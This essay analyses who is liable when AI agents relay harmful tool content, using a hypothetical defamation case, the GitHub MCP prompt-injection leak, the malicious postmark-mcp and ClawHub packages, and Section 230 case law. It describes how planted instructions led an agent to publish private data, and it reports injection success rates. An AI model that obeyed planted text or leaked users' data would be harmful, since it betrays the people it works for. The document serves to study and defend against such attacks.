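# Who is responsible when an AI agent passes on harmful content from its tools

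## How harmful content passes through an agent and who could answer for it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a code repository, and acting on what they return. Much of the text an agent handles therefore comes from strangers. Some of it is mistaken or fraudulent, and attackers write some of it for agents to find. If the agent repeats such text to a person or acts on it, someone may lose money or reputation. Liability law determines who pays for such losses, but judges and legislators developed most of it with newspapers, bookshops, telephone companies, manufacturers and employers in mind, and an agent somewhat resembles each of these.

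An agent usually involves several companies. The *model developer* trained the language model. The *orchestrator* is the software that chooses the tools, passes text between them and the model, and carries out actions. The term also covers the company behind that software. A *tool provider* supplies a service or program that the agent calls. The *deployer* puts the agent to use and sets its permissions, and may be the same company as the orchestrator. The *pipeline* is the whole chain from the user's request to the final output or action.

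Suppose company O builds a purchasing assistant on a language model from company M. A buyer asks the assistant to look into a supplier, S, before placing an order. The assistant calls a search tool that company T runs, and the tool returns a web page. The page contains a false claim that S is under investigation for fraud and an instruction for the assistant to warn every contact. The assistant rewords the claim and emails it to 200 people. As a result, S loses a contract worth 100,000 euros. Nobody can find the page's author.

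O also runs the assistant and gave it permission to send mail, so O is both orchestrator and deployer. No human read the message before it went out.

### One request, step by step

Programmers build this kind of assistant around a loop, which OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks into five steps. The application sends the model a request together with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and the values to give it. The application runs the tool. It then sends the model a second request with the tool's output included, and the model returns either a final answer or more tool calls, in which case the loop goes round again. For tools of this kind the model only ever produces text. It cannot search or send mail by itself: its output names the mail tool, a message and some addresses, and O's software does the sending. (Some model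 developers also run built-in tools on their own machines, and a developer that does so takes over part of the work of O and T.)

| Step | Who controls it | Who can see the text |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer types a request | The buyer | The buyer and O |
| O's software adds O's standing instructions and the list of tools, and sends everything to the model | O | O; M's computers process it |
| The model returns a call to the search tool | M trained the model; O chose it and instructed it | O; M's computers |
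| The search tool returns the page | T selects the page; its unknown author wrote it | T sees the query and the page, and O sees both |
| O's software adds the page to the conversation; the model writes a warning and returns a call to the mail tool | O passes the text on; M's model composes the warning | O; M's computers |
| O's software sends 200 messages | O | O and the recipients; the buyer sees whatever O's screen displays |

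O appears in every row, and Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to making O responsible for everything. Burgess walks through a very similar loop in nine steps and notes at each one who accepts what from whom. The software around the model is free to refuse both the model's recommendation and a tool's result, so on this account a tool that returns falsehoods does not relieve the software of responsibility. This fairly describes who could have stopped the text, but it leaves out who could have known that the text was false, and liability for other people's words often depends on knowledge.

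T knows very little about what happens next. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, is designed so that the full conversation stays with the orchestrator's program. A tool provider's program, or MCP server, receives only the context it needs and cannot inspect other servers. This boundary is sensible for security, but it means T receives a query about S without learning that the same assistant can send mail.

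M's computers process all the text, but its staff may be unable to read any of it. By default, according to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company's logs for monitoring abuse may hold prompts and responses for up to 30 days. OpenAI keeps no such record for customers approved for zero data retention. For these customers, it has previewed an automated system that looks for misuse across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the system returns the category and severity of an alert without the content. A court applying a rule about knowledge would have to decide whether M knows about text that its machines processed but its staff could not read.

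The MCP standard also divides up precautions. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers "must" sanitize what they return. The orchestrator's side "should" validate results before they reach the model, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and keep a log, and there "should" always be a human able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards "must" marks a requirement and "should" a strong recommendation, so the firmer obligation, as written, falls on T. The general principles in Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier version, are stricter about O's role, requiring the orchestrator's program to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. Neither version is law, and it isn't obvious what sanitizing would mean for T here. Software can strip malicious code out of a page, but it can't tell from the wording alone whether a sentence about a fraud investigation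 is true.

### Why planted text can steer a model

Besides the lie about S, the page contains an order to the assistant. This order is an *indirect prompt injection*, which is text planted in material an agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application. Researchers have shown that the indirect technique works against real products, including a tool that connects agents to GitHub.

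It works because a language model receives O's standing instructions, the buyer's request and the page from T as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them all through the same layers of the network. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The piece compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database never runs the rest. A language model has no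 equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate, that line sits in the same sequence as the recruiter's own instructions. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its powers, and there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

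Developers do label which passages come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to take information from tool output without obeying it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these labels hold. They trained simple classifiers to identify a passage's label from a model's internal activity. The training passages were identical under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label itself. When the classifiers were then applied to a conversation in which style and label disagreed, their readings followed the style. In one open model, passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 percent with correct labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent when every label marked them as the user's words. The effect carries over to behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to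 make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where this internal confusion was lowest and 70 percent of the time where it was highest. Labels and warnings are still worth having, but they are not a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes.

An injection can fail at several points. The attacker has to control some outside text, and the instruction has to survive the application's processing and reach a function that can do damage. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) uses this condition to define the vulnerability. If T's tool had returned only the first two lines of each page, or if O had left out the mail tool, the order to warn every contact might have failed. The model also has to follow the order. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses that the presence of an injection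 and its success are separate events, so finding planted text on the page does not by itself prove that the text caused the mail. The assistant might have sent a warning because of the fraud claim alone.

Recent models follow planted instructions much less often than older ones did. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in this area. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and, in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, a success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. That risk is small for a single buyer but larger for a company whose agents read millions of pages, since an attacker can plant the same text in many places with almost no effort.

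These tests also measure only whether a model obeys the planted instruction, so a model could pass all of them and still repeat the lie.

### Harmful words and harmful actions

If the assistant had ignored the order and simply told the buyer that S was under investigation for fraud, S would still have a grievance. Yet the assistant would have passed an injection test, because it would only have answered the buyer's question about S with a claim it found on a page.

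Harm by words occurs when a false statement reaches a person, and the damage depends on what that person then thinks or does. An agent can also cause harm by action, such as forwarding a payroll file to a stranger or paying a forged invoice, and the damage then happens before anyone has formed a view.

Engineers have better defences against harmful actions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a *source*, which is a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A company can limit a sink without knowing whether any given text is honest. OpenAI compares this to limiting a customer service employee who may issue refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes lie and succeed, so it caps the refunds. David C passes on a similar rule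 of thumb, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant built on this rule could read an unknown web page, but would then lose the ability to mail 200 people.

It is harder to decide where to set a limit on harmful words. OpenAI concedes that detecting a well-made prompt injection is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It gives the example of an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was disguised as a routine office email about a restructuring and worked half the time in testing.

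The case of supplier S involves both an action and harmful content. A confirmation prompt could have stopped the program from sending the mail, but S lost its contract because of what the mail said. S could therefore complain that O spread a falsehood, or that O let a program write to 200 people based on information from an unknown web page. Different rules would govern the two complaints.

### Fault, defects and shared liability

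A *tort* is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. The details of tort law vary by country, but they share an outline across the common-law systems, where judges built up much of the law case by case.

The general-purpose tort is *negligence*. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others), breached it, and caused a loss by doing so. S would have trouble proving each of these. Courts are reluctant to find a duty where the only loss is financial, as it is here. Breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and a judge might well look to the MCP recommendations for evidence of that. On causation, O could argue that the page author's deliberate wrongdoing was the real cause. A third party's wrongdoing can break the chain of causation, but usually not when a careful defendant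 would have guarded against it. Both OpenAI and a government agency have published warnings about planted text, so O could hardly call it unforeseeable.

Negligence has variants for people who act through others. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply three of them to AI agents, working mainly from American law. A principal may be liable for selecting an agent without due diligence, for failing to supervise it, or *vicariously*, for a wrong the agent committed within its job even if the principal did nothing wrong. They acknowledge that the fit is imperfect because a language model cannot consent to the relationship as an employee does. Holding the agent itself liable is also unlikely to succeed. Air Canada tried to disown a promise its chatbot had made by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost.

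Under *strict liability*, a defendant can be liable however careful it was. The main example is liability for defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. Gabison and Xian describe the American rule as letting the injured person claim against any link in the supply chain. (For design defects, courts often compare the product with safer alternatives, which makes the test something like negligence.) Whether an agent is a product is open to dispute, because software has features of both a product and a service. Gabison and Xian think that more autonomous agents are closer to services, which would favour negligence. The argument for strict liability is that a user can neither inspect a model for defects nor repair it, so the provider can prevent accidents more cheaply. Providers answer that they cannot foresee what customers will do with the model. M, for instance, may not have known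 that O would connect the model to a mailbox.

If more than one party is liable, *joint and several liability* can matter most. Under this rule, the victim can collect the full damages from any liable party, which must then recover the others' shares from them. Suppose S is owed 100,000 euros, and a court assigns 70 percent of the blame to the page's author, who is missing, 20 percent to O and 10 percent to T. If each owes only its own share, S collects 30,000 euros and bears the other 70,000 itself. Under joint and several liability, S can collect all 100,000 from O, which can then claim 10,000 from T but has no real prospect of recovering the author's share. Many American states have limited the rule, partly because of such outcomes. These figures also depend on a court being able to divide the blame, which becomes hard in pipelines that run through several companies' agents.

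### Carriers, distributors and publishers

The common law has an older scheme for harm caused by words, developed for defamation (false statements that damage a reputation). An *intermediary* is a party that carries, stores or displays content made by someone else. The scheme grades intermediaries by their part in spreading the statement and applies a different *knowledge standard* to each grade.

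A telephone company is a *carrier*. It transmits whatever callers say and is not liable for it. Telegraph companies, whose clerks had to read the messages, had weaker protection and could be liable if they had reason to know that a message was libelous. A bookshop, library or newsstand is a *distributor*. Nobody expects a bookseller to check every page, so a distributor is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the material was defamatory. A bookseller who keeps selling a book after a credible complaint can therefore no longer claim ignorance. A newspaper is a *publisher*. It chooses its words and is liable for them as an author would be. Traditionally it was liable even if it honestly believed the statement, although American constitutional law now requires some degree of fault in most cases. Attributing the claim to someone else does not usually help, because whoever repeats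 a libel is treated as having made it.

In the United States, a 1996 statute, Section 230, displaced much of this scheme for online services that pass on other people's content. People still use the underlying contrast between a *passive conduit*, which transmits content without choosing or changing it, and an *active contributor*, which helps create, select or reshape the content enough to be held responsible for it. In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) uses this contrast against AI summaries. A traditional search engine helps people find what others have written, whereas an AI summary rewrites it. He compares this rewriting to a newspaper's editorial discretion.

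The comparison fits O's assistant closely, since it composed a new message and emailed it. But no editor at O exercised any discretion. M's model produced the words, but M didn't choose the topic or know the recipients. T didn't change the page, but its software selected that page from all the others, and a telephone company doesn't select what it carries. None of the three knew the claim was false, and no one had complained to any of them.

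S has lost 100,000 euros and has no author to sue. Does it have a claim against O, T or M, and would the answer change if S had written to one of them about the page a week earlier?

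## Two tool incidents: the GitHub server and the postmark-mcp package

Company T, the search provider in the example, returned the page about S exactly as its unknown author wrote it. Two incidents from 2025 help judge how far that excuses T. In May, researchers showed that GitHub's MCP server could accurately deliver a stranger's text that led an agent to publish private data. In September, a security company found that a mail tool's developer had added a line of code that secretly sent the developer a copy of every message. The mail tool's developer is obviously at fault. The GitHub case is harder because everyone except the attacker had a legitimate purpose, and each could have done something to prevent the leak.

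### An accurate tool and a stranger's text

GitHub hosts programmers' code in repositories, which can be public or private. Its MCP server lets an agent read and change a user's repositories once the user connects it. Anyone can post an *issue* (a bug report or a request) in a public repository, so an agent that works through those issues reads text from strangers.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two researchers at the Zurich security company. They set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and posted an issue with a planted instruction in the public repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied what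 it found into a proposed code change in the public repository, where anyone could see it. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. No real user lost anything, and the test shows that such a leak was possible but not how often it happened.

The developer Simon Willison, quoted in DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, says that a leak like this needs access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. In Invariant's test, the user granted the access, GitHub's open issue tracker let in the stranger's text, and the server's tools for editing public repositories let the agent send the data out. The leak would have failed if any one of these had been missing, so it is possible to argue that almost everyone involved was responsible.

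GitHub's server worked as advertised. It returned the issue as posted and made the changes that the agent requested with the user's permission. But whereas T sees only a single search query, every step of this leak went through GitHub's server. The agent used it to read the stranger's issue, open the private repositories and write to the public one. In principle, GitHub could have looked for that sequence.

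GitHub added protections later that year. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the hosted version of the server would scan what agents send to public repositories and block passwords and other credentials by default. The company acknowledged that the scan would not stop leaks of other data, so it would not have caught the salary in Invariant's demonstration. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would strip hidden text from issues, pull requests and comments by default, which doesn't remove visible instructions. The same release introduced an optional Lockdown mode, which withholds content in public repositories if its author lacks permission to change the code. In this mode, an agent that tries to open a stranger's issue gets an error, which would probably have stopped the leak in the demonstration.

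The mode can also hide useful contributions. DevClass called a similar filter crude when it was only a proposal, because it would hide many of them. Bug reports from strangers are a major reason to have public issues, which may be why GitHub leaves the mode off by default. A bug could also let outsiders' text through to the model. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes how the server stored the result of checking who could see and change a repository, then reused one user's result for another.

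Anthropic made both the application and the model, so it had two chances to prevent the leak. The application required the user to confirm each tool call by default, but it also offered an "Always Allow" setting, and Invariant Labs reports that many users choose it and stop watching. Even users who keep the prompts tend to tire of them. DevClass points out that a confirmation only protects someone who reads all the details of the action, which becomes a burden when an agent makes hundreds of calls. A fixed rule in the application would have protected users better. Invariant recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this leak whether or not anybody noticed the planted text.

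As the model developer, Anthropic could have trained Claude 4 Opus to resist what Invariant considered a fairly simple attack. Invariant doubts that training alone could be enough, because what counts as a leak depends on the deployment. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions inside issues, but it can't teach the model which of a user's repositories hold secrets or which files the user would be willing to publish.

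The user's mistake was to give the agent access to private repositories for a job that concerned a public one. A narrower access token would have prevented the leak. A professional programmer can fairly be criticized for this, but only mildly, because the request itself was harmless and Invariant concedes that token permissions are often too rigid for the work people want agents to do. A user who keeps the confirmation prompts and approves the step that leaks the data is perhaps more to blame, since the prompt would have shown private details about to be posted on a public page.

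Invariant is a little inconsistent about where the fault lies. It first announces a critical vulnerability in GitHub's official server, but later says that the server's code has no flaw, that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching it, and that the solution has to come at the level of the agent system, which in practice mostly means the orchestrator and the deployer. Invariant sells products for that level, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument is sound, if incomplete. An agent that can also read web pages and mailboxes will meet planted text that GitHub never handled. But a tool provider can prevent some of these leaks by itself, as lockdown mode shows, if users will accept a less useful tool.

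### A mail tool that copied its users' mail

Companies use Postmark to send messages such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server for it on GitHub. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), another developer copied the code and uploaded it under the same name, postmark-mcp, to npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages that GitHub runs.

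The first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to the author's address. The security company Koi, whose software had flagged the change, published its findings on 25 September 2025 and described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, followed early the next day. The author never replied to Koi's questions but deleted the package.

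Koi's account of the damage doesn't fit the dates in The Hacker News (2025). Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily routine and warns of agents copying mail to an outsider "for months". According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If so, all 15 clean versions appeared within about two days, and the copying had gone on for eight days when Koi published.

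The download figures have the same problem. Koi gives 1,500 downloads "every single week", whereas The Hacker News gives 1,643 in total. Both can be right if the package existed for only about ten days, but then Koi's wording overstates what was roughly one week of downloads. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily by guessing that 20 percent of the weekly downloads were in active use, or about 300 organizations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeats the 300 organizations but derives them from 15,000 users, which must be a slip, since 20 percent of 15,000 is 3,000. One developer can also download a package several times. None of these accounts names a victim.

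The dates matter for fault as well as scale. A business could more easily claim that it had been careful but unlucky if it had relied on a tool with a long clean record than if it had relied on a package that was a few days old and carried the name of a company that had not published it. Semgrep notes that developers generally avoid packages that are brand new or have few downloads, and that anyone who took the genuine server from GitHub would have been safe.

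A better model would not have prevented the postmark-mcp theft. In the GitHub case, the leak happened because the model followed a stranger's instructions. With postmark-mcp, the model made an ordinary request to send an email, and the package added the extra recipient afterwards. Nothing odd would have been visible to the model or to a user who approved every message. Apart from the package's author, only the deployer who chose the package and the registry that offered it could have prevented the theft. The deployer could also have found the copies in its mail logs, but only after the first messages had gone out.

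Postmark said that it had no involvement in the package, that someone had impersonated it, and that it had not published its own server on npm before the incident. It asked customers to use only the tools listed in its official documentation. It would be odd to hold the victim of an impersonation liable for not claiming its own name on npm first. That would have been an easy precaution for one registry, but there are many registries.

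### What a directory owes the people who install from it

Koi reported the package to npm, but the author took it down. Neither Koi nor The Hacker News reports any statement from npm. Semgrep says that publishing there takes only an account and a single command. After other attacks that September, GitHub had announced stricter logins, changes to the access tokens that publishers use, and a scheme for trusted publishers. Semgrep objects that none of these measures helps when people install an unofficial package. The author of postmark-mcp had not broken into anyone's account, so a stricter login would not have stopped them.

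Under older defamation law, a registry would most resemble a bookshop, whose liability depends on what it knew or had reason to know. Modern rules for online services are often similar. Under *notice-and-takedown*, an intermediary becomes liable only if it fails to act after someone tells it about unlawful content.

This model fits software badly in one respect. Deleting a defamatory web page stops people from reading it, but installed copies of a package keep running after a registry deletes it. Koi stressed that existing copies of postmark-mcp were still forwarding mail after the package had disappeared from npm. Deletion protects only people who haven't installed the package yet. To protect the others, a registry needs a way to warn them, as a manufacturer does when it recalls a product. The OSV entry partly meets this need, because security software can check a company's installed packages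 against the database and raise an alarm.

A larger case in early 2026 raised the question of what a directory can do before anyone complains. OpenClaw, formerly called Moltbot and ClawdBot, is an open-source personal assistant that people extend with add-on packages called *skills*. Its official directory is ClawHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) warned of more than 230 harmful skills found on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media tools, and their convincing documentation tricked people into installing malware.

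The higher counts came from people who checked more of the directory or did so later. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports an audit by Koi, dated 1 February, of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi judged 341 of them malicious, about 12 percent, and traced 335 of those to a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. By 5 February, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, researchers had tied 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes the same pattern of attackers registering as developers and uploading skills in bulk.

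ClawHub had hardly any checks on who could publish. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could upload packages. One account uploaded 677 of the 1,184 packages, so limiting uploads per account or reviewing the most active uploaders would have dealt with over half the problem without sophisticated code analysis.

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, responded by partnering with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. According to The Decoder, VirusTotal scans every skill on publication and repeats the scans daily, and ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that ClawHub had since removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

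OpenSourceMalware found that removing a skill from ClawHub left a copy in a public GitHub repository that backed up the whole directory. It also identified 40 skills that contained no obvious malware but whose documentation sent users to the same malicious website. Scanning only a skill's own files is less useful against these, although VirusTotal's analysis also follows references to other scripts and resources.

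An open-source project managed to introduce automatic scanning on ClawHub, so it is difficult for a large directory to argue that scanning is impractical. It is less clear whether scanning would have caught postmark-mcp, because sending blind copies is a normal function of a mail program and the extra line would not necessarily look like malware. Koi's software flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions, so a directory would have to compare each update with the previous version as well as check new tools. For postmark-mcp, the easiest check would have been whether the person publishing a tool under a company's name had any connection with that company.

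The kind of directory should matter too. People who install a skill from their assistant's official marketplace may reasonably assume that someone has reviewed it. A general registry such as npm doesn't give that impression, and its users are mostly programmers. But once someone reports a specific package, this difference should no longer matter. The operators of either directory then know what to check, and checking one package takes little work given the harm it may be doing.

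### How often planted instructions still succeed

If the victim of the GitHub leak had been real and had sued for negligence, they would have had to show that reasonable care would have prevented the leak. That would be hard to show if reasonable care means making sure that the model never obeys planted text. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain whatever product they buy, and to be wary of any product whose makers promise to "stop" it. Filters that search for known phrases are a particularly poor defence, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Invariant found that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its attack.

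Developers publish estimates of the remaining risk in *system cards*, which report the safety tests of a new model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August 2026 update to one such card. Some of its figures come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI has separately compared GPT-Red with human attackers, and VentureBeat reports a figure for an Anthropic model working in a web browser. These percentages measure different things.

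| Model | What the figure counts | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions (GPT-Red wrote the attacks) | About 0.05% succeeded | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Attempts that place an instruction in material from a tool | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% succeeded | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.1 | Test scenarios in which the attacker found a successful indirect attack | 84% for GPT-Red, 13% for humans | OpenAI |
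| Claude Opus 4.8 | Attacks on a browser agent before safeguards engaged | 31% succeeded | VentureBeat |

For agents, the second row matters most. An average of 3.77 percent means roughly one attempt in 27 worked. If attempts were independent and each had that chance, someone who planted 20 instructions would have a 54 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and the attacks in a test are not a sample of what agents ordinarily meet, so, as TechRepublic rightly points out, the rates do not give the probability of a breach in a working product. The rates do suggest that a patient attacker should not expect every attempt to fail.

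The third row shows how much any reported score depends on the attacker. Human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in only 13 percent of scenarios, which would have made it look fairly robust, but a stronger attacker succeeded in 84 percent. GPT-5.1 is an older model, so these numbers don't represent the current state of the art.

The choice of test cases matters just as much. In its system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI said that its two injection tests came from the same data it had used for training, so they could not show how well the model would handle new attacks. A company that quoted such a score in court would show only that the model resists attacks it was trained on.

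The developers are also hard to rank. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic used its own browser test and an external benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, while OpenAI used an internal test of connected services. Opus 5's score on the Gray Swan benchmark is based on giving the attacker 15 attempts, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's 3.77 percent.

There is still good evidence of progress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result to date on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Opus 5 later withstood every attack in the browser test. The 31 percent for Opus 4.8 suggests that some of the protection comes from safeguards around the model. A deployer who runs a model without its developer's safeguards therefore can't rely on scores the developer obtained with them.

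Even so, not every successful injection is the result of negligence, because reasonable care does not require what nobody can achieve. A company that suffers a prompt injection may have used every defence on the market, whereas a company that still leaves its database open to SQL injection is easy to criticise.

Its choice of what the agent could do is much easier to criticise. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain direct access to any tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with ordinary code that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. He also advises them to log tool calls, since an attacker will usually fail a few times first and those failures may give a warning. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. That last point could matter a great deal in a negligence case, because it means the decision to use an agent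 at all may have been careless.

In Invariant's test, confining the agent to one repository would have met this standard with almost no loss of usefulness, because the user only wanted help with a public project. For someone whose work constantly moves between repositories, the same restriction would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and leaving it out would be less clearly unreasonable.

### Whether filtering is the integrator's job

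A supplier that accepts all this can still say that someone else should take the precautions. The clearest public dispute about this concerns MCP itself, which Anthropic created in 2024 and donated to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. MCP software can start a tool as a program on the user's own machine. The security company OX Security found that if a product lets outsiders influence the command that starts the tool, they may be able to run their own commands on that machine. Tom's Hardware reports that the weakness was a design choice in the official starter code, so developers who built on it inherited the weakness by default. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

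Many accounts also report that Anthropic said checking the input is the developer's responsibility. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes that description to OX rather than to Anthropic. It also reports that OX had run commands on six live platforms with paying customers, and that the research led to more than ten catalogue entries for flaws rated high or critical. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, said the findings showed "a shocking gap" in the security of basic AI infrastructure.

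The *Ox Security Report* by flyingpenguin lists four changes that OX had proposed: blocking high-risk programs unless a developer expressly permits them, making developers switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before they use changeable commands, replacing free-form commands with a fixed manifest, and having marketplaces verify who a developer is. Anthropic declined all four. OX calls this "Fault-Diversion" because it leaves every company downstream to do difficult security work that the supplier could have done once. The post is harsher and accuses Anthropic of understanding the problem and leaving it to others.

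Anthropic's position is reasonable. A component built to start programs will start whatever program it is given. Only the company that builds the product knows whether a command came from its own administrator or from a stranger, and that company chose to give strangers access. But when many separate companies make the same mistake with the same starter code, the code is probably part of the cause. The critics have the better argument about defaults. Requiring developers to switch on the dangerous mode would have left them just as free and made careless mistakes much harder to make. GitHub took this approach when it made the removal of hidden text automatic, although it left users to find the more powerful Lockdown mode themselves.

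This dispute is about commands in a configuration file, and it settles less about planted text than it seems to. A supplier can list which programs are safe to start, but no one can do the same for text. That also limits what the MCP standard can achieve by requiring servers to sanitize their output. When the planted text is a well-written lie, the party that decides what the agent may do next is better placed to prevent harm than the party that fetched the page.

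T is much closer to GitHub than to postmark-mcp's developer. It returned the page unchanged and had no reason to suspect it. It also had fewer options than GitHub, because it saw one query and none of the emails, and a web search engine can't limit itself to authors it already trusts. T could have stripped hidden text from the page. That might have removed the order to warn every contact, if the order was hidden, but it would have left the fraud claim. The case against T is therefore weak. The case against O is much stronger, because O allowed a program that reads unknown web pages to write to 200 people without asking anyone. Contracts between O and T may move the cost from one to the other, but S has not signed them. If S had written to T a week earlier, T would have been in the position of a directory that had received a report about one package, and could easily have removed the page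 from its results. But anyone could check the line of code in Koi's report, whereas T would have had only S's word that S was not under investigation.

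## Meta's AI-written scam advertisements and Section 230 in the United States

In an American court, T could probably ignore a letter from S and still owe nothing. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most civil claims over other people's content, normally even after a complaint. It doesn't protect them from claims over content they helped to create. That distinction is harder to apply when a company's AI writes text at a stranger's prompting than on an ordinary message board. In March 2026, a federal judge in California had to apply the statute to two lawsuits about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

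### What the statute covers

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two cases from New York. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop. CompuServe wasn't liable for a libel in a newsletter it carried, because it hadn't reviewed the newsletter and had no reason to know about the libel. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous user had accused a brokerage firm of fraud on a rival service, Prodigy. A state court treated Prodigy like a newspaper because it set rules for its message boards and removed offensive posts. A service could therefore make its legal position worse by moderating. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes this as a "perverse incentive" in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

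Subsection (c)(1) removes the incentive. Nobody who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" matter a great deal for AI because they allow one text to have several content providers. A company that helped write a post can't rely on (c)(1) merely because a user wrote most of it.

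Section 230 doesn't specify whether a service becomes liable once it is told about harmful content, and an early case settled the question. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to the company. He later argued that Section 230 had abolished only the strict rule for publishers, so a service that knew about a libel should still be liable as a distributor. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, disagreed. It regarded distributors as a kind of publisher and feared that services, unable to investigate every complaint, would delete whatever anyone complained about. This fear was reasonable, because two leaders of the brokerage in the Prodigy case later pleaded guilty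 to securities fraud, and deleting the accusations on demand could have suppressed a fair warning. But the ruling left people in Zeran's position with nobody to sue if they could not find the author.

In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a website for finding flatmates, the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to say what they would accept in a flatmate. Because the site had required these answers, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, it lost its Section 230 protection for them. It kept that protection for whatever users typed into an open comment box.

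Under this test, a company can change a text considerably without becoming responsible for it. The court gave the example of a website that corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length. If the message is libelous, the website has not contributed to the libel. A website that deletes the word "not" from a sentence denying that someone stole a painting has created the libel itself. (Roommates.com eventually won its case anyway, because the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012 that the housing law didn't apply to people choosing whom to live with.)

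### Two lawsuits about penny stocks

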